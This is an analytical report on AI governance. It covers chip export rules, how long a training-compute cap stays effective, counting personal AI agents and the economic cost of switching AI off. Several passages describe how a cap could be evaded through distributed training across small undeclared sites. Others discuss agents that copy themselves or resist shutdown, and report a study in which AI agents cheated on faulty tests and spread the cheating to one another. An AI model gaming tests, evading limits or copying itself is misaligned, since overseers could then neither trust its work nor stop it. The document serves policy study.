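A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats large chip rentals to Chinese companies much like sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as based in its ultimate parent's country.

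The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or some 300 B200s. INF Tech's rental was several times the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by listing a large cluster as several small ones.

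Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file reports.

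The rule probably still leaves a gap for data centres in the United States. It applies to exports and later transfers of chips, and Tan explained in May that a sale to an American company inside the country is not an export. Chinese customers might therefore turn to those data centres. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, would also cover them by redefining remote access as an export.

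Tan also gives reasons for leaving the rentals alone. A government can cut off access only once, and doing so early gives up a threat that might be more useful later. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025, and its companies would have more reason to buy from Huawei. US law lets American intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so a cutoff would also take away one way of seeing what Chinese developers are doing.

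### Which chips an inspector could still find

Renting is the least worrying route for a future agreement, because the chips stay in a building whose operator knows the customer and can end the service within hours. Operators generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they technically could. The new rule may even create a record of how many chips Chinese customers rent, which is now the least-known quantity, if data centres apply for licences instead of dropping those customers. Customers who lose access may turn to smugglers, which would make the chips harder to count later.

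The line between renting and owning chips is not always clear. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took the company's Malaysian business as collateral, which gave Alibaba a stronger claim on the chips there than an ordinary renter has.

A licensed chip has a known first buyer, so inspectors would have a list to start from. But the buyer may have moved or resold the chips by the time anyone checks, and although the United States can refuse further shipments, it can't take back chips already delivered.

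No such list exists for smuggled chips. If Epoch AI is right, US regulators have lost track of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even the low figure is nearly three times the roughly 100,000 needed for a hidden training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips are not all in one place, and some will be hard to keep working because Nvidia won't service them.

Smuggled chips may be easier for the Chinese government to find than for the US government. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, smuggled chips appear in ordinary business records in China, and the Chinese government could use those records to find many of the chips if it wanted a full inventory. If it wanted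 to cheat, it could leave them off its declaration, and foreign inspectors would have no export record to compare the declaration with.

### Checking where a chip is

Some proposals would use the chips to detect when they have been moved. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without copying the key or leaving a genuine chip behind to answer.

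The law still did not require these checks in November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions Senate proposals for the Commerce Department to track AI chips and make sure nobody diverts them, alongside bills that would let Congress review licences for sales to China.

Location checks would have caught a case like Megaspeed's sooner, since Nvidia would not have needed to search warehouses for 50,000 chips. They would help much less with chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to connect them to an American server. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or in China, and the check can't tell which. It would at least give inspectors the serial numbers of the chips to ask about.

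## How long a cap on training compute would stay effective

Training methods improve every year, so developers can train more capable models with the same compute. This makes a fixed cap on training FLOP less effective over time, even if nobody breaks it, and reduces the number of hidden chips an agreement could tolerate. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is a useful case because the draft text gives a number for almost every limit.

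### What the draft would allow

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Many of those models have public weights that nobody can withdraw, so the draft lets people keep using them and restricts only further training.

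Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore carry on but would have no practical way to exceed the cap.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses could get exemptions.

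Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more burdensome restrictions as political support grows, because they don't expect governments to accept everything at once. Arms control has usually developed this way. But training methods would keep improving during the early stages, so by the time a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect, developers could train more capable models within it than they can now.

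### Why the same capability gets cheaper

The training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Researchers call this "algorithmic progress", although much of it comes from better data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calculates from OpenAI's models that the compute needed for a given score on that test has fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

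Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training, the long first phase of training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. Image recognition improved at nearly the same rate.

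The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each score fell. The annual reductions ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold and an average, weighted toward scores with better data, of about 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

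A commenter on the post suspected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, made later ones look more efficient than they were. Without Grok 3 and one of Meta's Llama models, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. Other problems are harder to correct. Newer models may have trained on the benchmark questions, and reasoning models earn some of their higher scores by using more compute per answer, which doesn't count as training compute. Still, the commenter expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, close to the 20-fold Scher expected.

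Scher's figures are higher partly because they measure how quickly developers catch up to capabilities that already exist. Once someone has trained a strong model, others know it is possible and can distil it into one that needs less compute. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. Under a cap, the compute needed for existing capabilities would probably keep falling at the faster catch-up rate. New capabilities would have to come from better methods alone, because nobody could legally train a larger model for others to copy.

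### When a capability falls below the cap

Suppose that a capability costs C FLOP to train today, the cap is L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. The number of years until someone can train that capability within the cap is

t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5×10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the compute needed to reach a frontier capability. That is 500 times the draft's cap. The table shows how long the compute needed would take to fall below the cap at different rates of decline. The rates include the main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which leaves out distilled models and relies heavily on 12 Llama models.

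| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Years to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 5.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6-fold | 3.5 |
| Ho, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2.7 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.5 |

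The catch-up rates apply to a capability that already exists, and a rate between 10-fold and 20-fold a year seems more likely than either extreme. At that rate, the cap would stay effective for two to three years. Under Ho's 80% range, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, it would last anywhere from nine years to about a year and a half.

A cap one-tenth as high would stay effective for only 2.1 years longer at the 3-fold rate and about seven months longer at the 60-fold rate.

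The formula also assumes steady progress. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make a cap obsolete with little warning.

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. Each reduction would ban training runs that were previously legal, so each could meet new opposition.

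### How many hidden chips would be too many

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision the draft uses for counting FLOP. If a training run uses 40% of that speed, each chip does about 3×10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so about 320 H100s could reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips could reach about 2×10²⁷ FLOP in the same period if someone gathered them all in one place.

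Reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a thousand times as many chips, about 320,000. A cheat could use fewer by training for longer than 90 days or by using 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast. This is mainly why the earlier estimate for a run of that size was only about 100,000.

The number also falls over time if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach. This is how many H100s someone would need to train the 5×10²⁶ FLOP capability in 90 days:

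| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 160,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| 10-fold | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 60-fold | 160,000 | 2,700 | 45 | 1 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a hidden stock of 20,000 chips that is too small today would be more than enough in a year, even if no more chips were hidden. After four years, 16 H100s would be enough, and the draft doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster of that size. Inspectors would then have to look for even smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

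### Training across many small sites

Someone evading the cap might not need to gather the chips in one place. Developers normally do so because slow links can leave chips idle while they wait for data, as *Agora* (2026) explains.

DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, needs much less communication between sites than standard training. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared version. If they do this every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much data. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* introduced a version in which the sites exchange the model piece by piece and don't wait for a site that is slow or has broken down.

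Google DeepMind used the training method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The paper also reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In real training runs, the method produced models almost as accurate as conventionally trained ones (64.1% compared with 64.4%).

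The draft treats separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Google DeepMind's run used slower links. The draft also covers chips on slower links if they work on the same task, but inspectors would first have to discover that they do.

With 16 H100s at each site, 20 undeclared sites could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, if spreading out the work didn't reduce efficiency. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 sites, far beyond anything Google DeepMind tried. Its experiments used thousands of real chips, and its modelling of hardware failures divided millions of hypothetical chips into at most 16 groups.

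Model quality can also fall as the number of sites grows. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., November 2026) reduced this loss by having each site send only a small part of its weights, but to more of the other sites.

Memory is another obstacle, because most of these methods need a full copy of the model at every site. The draft limits undeclared clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which is enough to train a model of roughly 80 billion parameters at the commonly used figure of around 16 bytes per parameter. Barnett cites a model that would fit within this limit, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, which a smaller group trained over the internet.

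Researchers are working on both obstacles. *FoMoE* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a full copy of the model at each site. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues compressed one kind of traffic by more than 95% and trained billion-parameter models over links of 300 megabits a second, about the speed of a good home connection.

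Governments could respond by lowering the memory limit or the permitted cluster size, though they would then have more sites to inspect. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, but Barnett warns that a competent adversary might be able to disguise these patterns.

### Getting more from finished models

A cap on training also does not cover improvements that come from running a model for longer, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem at length before answering. According to an estimate that Ho cites, early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. The draft's limit on further training would make it harder to turn old models into better reasoners, but people could still run existing reasoning models for as long as they liked.

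A dangerous task that needed a huge amount of inference could run only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But some dangerous tasks need very little inference. Scher points to a paper in which language models produced working software attacks for about $24 each.

The hardware needed to run a given capability also shrinks, so the models that fit on consumer graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven and a half months older, with less than half as many parameters and about a tenth of the training compute. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the newer model takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card. However, it writes much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run than the older model at the prices Scher compared.

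The strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, still need a server. But if someone trained a dangerous model despite the cap, monitoring servers might be enough for only about a year. After that, models with similar capabilities could run on gaming computers, which no proposed inspection system could cover.

### What could slow the decline

The cap itself might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model. Transformers were about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. If better methods help most in large runs, much of the measured progress happened because training runs were growing. Under a cap they would stop growing, and methods developed for huge runs would help less in small ones. The compute needed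 for a frontier capability would then fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that better algorithms made training about 2.2 times more efficient each year at 10²³ FLOP. But their largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure relies on a 100,000-fold extrapolation. It also leaves out improvements made after pre-training.

Developers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and the draft would ban those experiments. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

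Researchers would adapt to a cap, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing, but adds that people with limited compute might develop methods suited to small training runs, as academic labs already do. Gains from better data may not depend on scale either. Ho notes that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

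A cap on training compute would still hold AI back even after losing much of its effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and companies would be unlikely to pay for that growth if smaller runs worked as well. Suppose that after 2.7 years, better methods had reduced the compute needed to match today's frontier models to below the cap. At that rate of growth, developers without a cap would be using the same methods with nearly 80 times as much compute as they use now. The cap would therefore still have delayed much stronger models, but it would no longer stop developers from reaching today's frontier capabilities, including any that are already dangerous.

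Restricting research could make the cap last longer. If restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from 10-fold to 2-fold a year, the cap in the example would last nine years instead of 2.7. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary, and Barnett thinks a government would probably need some of them to restrain AI for more than a few months. The restrictions would reduce scientists' freedom and require governments to track thousands or tens of thousands of researchers and interview them about their work. An authoritarian government could abuse those powers.

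Interviews would help little if AI systems could do the research themselves, because the draft lets people keep running existing models. AI shows early signs of speeding up software work at the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

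## Counting AI agents that do economic work

Agents that can help with AI research can also shop, answer email and do paid work, and in 2026 companies began offering millions of them to the public. Some researchers think the sheer number of agents is a danger. They argue that once many agents compete for money and computing power, the ones best at spreading will become the most common, whatever their makers wanted. If they are right, governments would have to agree on limits before that competition began.

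### The selection argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he imagined a society of digital minds that can copy themselves. Some keep time for friendship, art and play, while others put everything into growth. The minds devoted to growth end up with most of the resources, even if they start as a small minority. Holding back alone doesn't help, because whoever does so ends up with a shrinking share. The same applies to a country that restrains its digital population while its rivals let theirs grow.

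Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could steer such a process. A stable alliance of leading powers would count, so a lasting AI agreement between the United States and China might come close. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will go well without a singleton, though he doesn't predict that it will go badly.

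*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the theory of natural selection to AI agents. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy whatever works.

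Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will imitate it. This can happen even if nobody wants dishonest agents and the agents don't intend anything. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's design spread at others' expense.

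He bases the argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is how strongly an agent has the trait, w is how many successors it leaves, and bars mark averages. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term covers changes between an agent and its successors, including any retraining.

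Suppose 10% of agents ignore spending limits, and people copy them 1.5 times as often as other agents. Their share rises to 14% after one round of copying, passes half after six rounds and reaches about 86% after ten. But if retraining after the first round removes the habit from 30% of the agents that have it, the share of agents that ignore limits goes back to 10%.

The equation doesn't include the number of agents. Ten million identical agents have no variation in z, so the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. Hendrycks expects stronger selection when there are many varied agents.

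The argument for a closing window also has to explain why an agreement would come too late once such agents exist. Bostrom points out that preventing dangerous types from arising is useless if some already exist, since those will multiply. Hendrycks adds that people may come to depend on released agents, which makes it harder to remove the bad ones. But Bostrom prefers to change which types prosper, through taxes, subsidies and bans on the worst, and a strong enough alliance could do that even after dangerous types had appeared. His paper therefore gives more support to the need for an agreement than to a deadline for reaching one.

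### Breeding instead of evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the main published reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that evolution can happen outside biology but argue that it can be more or less Darwinian, depending partly on how far someone directs it. In a talk titled *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he thinks developers can choose helpful, unaggressive AI in the same way, even in a highly competitive race.

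*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for being useful, which tends to make it submissive and even sycophantic rather than driven to dominate. On this view, the danger is that chatbots will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

Sycophancy is a problem for the optimists' view, though. Hendrycks warns that an agent can spread by merely appearing useful, and a flattering chatbot does roughly that. People choose it because they like it, whether or not it helps them. He also replies that a developer that breeds selfishness out of its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't.

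Owners can also retrain or withdraw an agent, which gives them far more control than a dog breeder has. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, all ran on the model GPT-6 Astra when they launched in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). By early December, OpenAI was sending many of the agents' tasks to other models.

As long as developers have that much control, the domestication view is the more convincing one. It is weaker for agents that people build from open-weight models and run on their own machines, because the original developer can't retrain these agents or switch them off.

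### Muse and Dots

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. Each Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and users can inspect a record of everything it has done.

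OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 and launched them in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users set what a Dot may do without asking, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says a separate check also takes place before it acts.

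Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse in six weeks. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that shopping was the most common use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives lower figures from Meta's internal data for a date some weeks after the launch.

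| What Meta counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| People who had set up a Muse by 21 October | more than 10 million |
| Share of them using it daily | about a quarter |
| People using it in some way each week, weeks after launch | more than 4 million |
| People giving it at least one prompt a week, at the same time | more than 3 million |
| Average purchase | more than $200 |

By 21 October Muse therefore had 10 million users, counting everyone who tried it, or about 2.5 million, counting only those who used it every day. All these figures come from the company that sells Muse, but according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, the largest matched an estimate that the market-research firm Sensor Tower had published that week.

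### What else could be counted

Counting running agents would be better than counting accounts, but only the companies that host the agents can do this directly. Outsiders have to look for traces, such as what agents do on websites and what they spend.

Some agents identify themselves online. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, part of a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, records that this OpenAI agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request. Websites can use the signature to recognise the agent, so large web-hosting companies could count its requests. That wouldn't give them the number of agents, because one agent can make thousands of requests in a day. Agents that don't sign their requests can look much like human visitors. The Index describes products and their controls, so it can show that a new kind of agent exists, but each product has one entry regardless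 of how many people use it.

Payment companies probably have the best records. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payment company Stripe, and the same wallet serves two rival agents, Grok Bot and Instinct. Stripe could therefore count purchases across all three, but it declined to comment for Osmonbekov's article. Without the number of purchases, nobody can use Meta's average of $200 to calculate how much money passed through agents in total. Payment records also miss most of what agents do, such as writing code or answering email.

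Developers' usage studies cover more kinds of work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an analysis of millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which 37.2% concerned computing and mathematical occupations. Such studies show what people use AI for, but not how many agents are doing the work. A percentage of conversations can stay the same while the number of agents grows tenfold, and a conversation may be a request for advice rather than an agent carrying out the work.

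Forecasts from the companies are even weaker evidence. Zuckerberg says Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. This is a plan for customers, it depends on costs falling a lot, and Meta hopes to earn a fee on each sale. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects shops to adopt agents unevenly, because many don't want to give up direct contact with their customers. Even if every customer had a Muse, we wouldn't know from that how independent those agents were.

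### Why one account is not one agent

Counting accounts can overstate the number of working agents. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT Enterprise customers get Dots switched on by default, so a count of everyone with access would include employees who have never used one.

An account can also stand for several agents. At the launch, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control more than one Dot. Every active Muse comes with a Sentinel, which Meta calls an agent, so one Muse could count as two agents. OpenAI also sends a Dot's tasks to different models, so what looks like one assistant may be several models.

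Researchers also have difficulty counting agents. Vaid's study covers 20,111 agents, but Vaid counts each session in which a model submitted work as a separate agent, and counts it again in every round of an experiment. About 80% of these agents were sessions of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The number of independent decision-makers matters more for an agreement than the number of sessions. A million copies of one model are in this sense one party, because they have the same weights and the same developer, who can change or stop all of them. If governments wanted every copy of Muse to obey a new rule, they would have to negotiate with Meta, not with 10 million agents.

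Copies of the same agent can work for people with opposing interests, so they are not one party in every sense. If one copy of Muse haggles with another over a used car, neither user wants the two to cooperate. Hendrycks also notes that agents can spread their design by helping similar agents, as animals spread their genes by helping relatives. Copies that began to favour each other over their users would be much more like a single party, and the developer might no longer control them.

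### How cheating spread between agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments with six models, published in November 2026, to test whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. In each experiment, agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it requires. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

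When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

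Vaid studied larger groups by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one cheater in each. Every agent could see its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

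These results matter for the selection argument because they show a trait passing between agents without anyone copying or retraining a model. Boudry's comparison with dog breeding assumes that someone chooses which traits to pass on. No person did so here, though the automatic test that accepted the cheats could count as a form of selection.

The cheating didn't last, however. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Selection needs traits that persist from one generation to the next, and the cheating mostly disappeared when the task changed.

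The agents also gained no money or computing power that would let them multiply, and nobody made more copies of the successful ones, so the experiments show imitation without selection. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A population consisting mostly of one susceptible model could therefore pick up a bad habit very quickly, while a mixed population would include some agents that resist it. But selection can also act on the differences between agents in a mixed population. A count of agents would be more useful if it were broken down by model, since the total doesn't show whether the population is mixed or mostly one susceptible model.

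### What a useful count would track

If the selection argument is right, the agents to worry about are those that can gain resources, keep running without an owner, copy themselves and resist being switched off. Someone could look for each property separately.

**Control of resources.** Muse can make purchases but has no money of its own. The user approves each total, Link can issue a card that works only for that purchase, and Muse never sees the user's payment details. Dots also spend through the user's accounts. The amount to track is how much agents can spend without a person's approval, especially money that no person can take back, such as funds in a cryptocurrency wallet that only an agent controls. Approval already has some gaps. The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT Agent can sometimes continue if the user doesn't answer its questions.

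Muse and Dots both work while their users are away. According to The Information, about a million people a week used Muse in some way without giving it a prompt. But both agents still depend on someone's account and a company's computers. An open-weight model that ran on a rented server and earned enough to pay its own bills would be much closer to an ownerless agent, and it would not appear in any company's user statistics. A useful count would include agents that are still acting after months without human instruction.

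**Self-copying.** A Muse that tried to copy itself elsewhere would have to get past the Sentinel and obtain the model's weights, which Meta presumably stores separately. An agent built on an open-weight model could download its own weights, but it would still need money or stolen access to get hardware to run the copy on. Developers can test for this before release by giving an agent a limited budget and seeing whether it gets a second copy running.

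Bostrom thought that digital minds might double their numbers in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single agent would become about a million in 20 days if it could get enough hardware. Quarterly company figures could miss this growth entirely. Even one or a few agents that copy themselves and have no owner would therefore be a warning sign, while 10 million supervised shopping assistants may not be.

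Several parties can stop today's personal agents. The user can pause ChatGPT Agent at any time or disconnect Muse from a service. Meta and OpenAI can shut down the computers their agents run on, websites can refuse signed requests, and Stripe can decline payments. Meta also plans a version of Muse that encrypts the user's data with a key that only the user holds. That would protect privacy but prevent Meta from seeing what the agent was doing, even if the company could still turn the machine off. A useful count would include the agents that only one party can stop, and any that nobody can.

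By these measures, the personal agents of 2026 are weak evidence that the window is narrowing, and their spread can still be reversed. Their number is a better indicator of how many people and businesses would object if a government tried to switch them off.

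## What it would cost to switch AI off

How strongly people would object to switching AI off depends on what they would lose. Their dependence on AI is how much they would lose without it and how long they would need to adjust, which is different from how much they gained by adopting it. A company that replaced its support staff with a chatbot may have saved very little, but it would be in serious trouble if the chatbot stopped tomorrow, because the staff have gone.

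### Why use is a poor measure of dependence

Most published figures are counts of users. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Fortune reported the latest results in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers company profits.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
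|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | about 25% |
| Census Bureau | Computing and publishing firms that use AI | more than 60% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey | Surveyed companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, unchanged |

A business counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI handles every order. McKinsey's question comes closest to measuring what AI is worth, but a tiny effect on profit counts as much as a large one.

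Widespread use of AI can also change little. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers reported being more productive, but two years after ChatGPT's launch any effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 2%. Another survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), asked users how much time they saved and how much more they produced, and found almost no correlation between the two (0.008).

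Neither result shows that dependence is low. A Danish office worker's pay and hours could be unchanged even if they had forgotten how to do some tasks without AI. The Danish results also predate the agents of 2026.

### Existing models and continued progress

A training cap would leave existing models running, so a hospital or bank that relies on them would lose nothing on the day the cap took effect. But the hospital or bank would lose a great deal if governments also had to restrict inference, for example because someone had already trained a dangerous model.

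Investors depend on continued progress. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed that amount by late October. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some items unrelated to AI, so it does not represent one year's spending or money already spent.

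Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in total in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The increase equals roughly 1% of US GDP, but it contributes less than that to American growth because the companies import many of the chips and build some of the data centres abroad.

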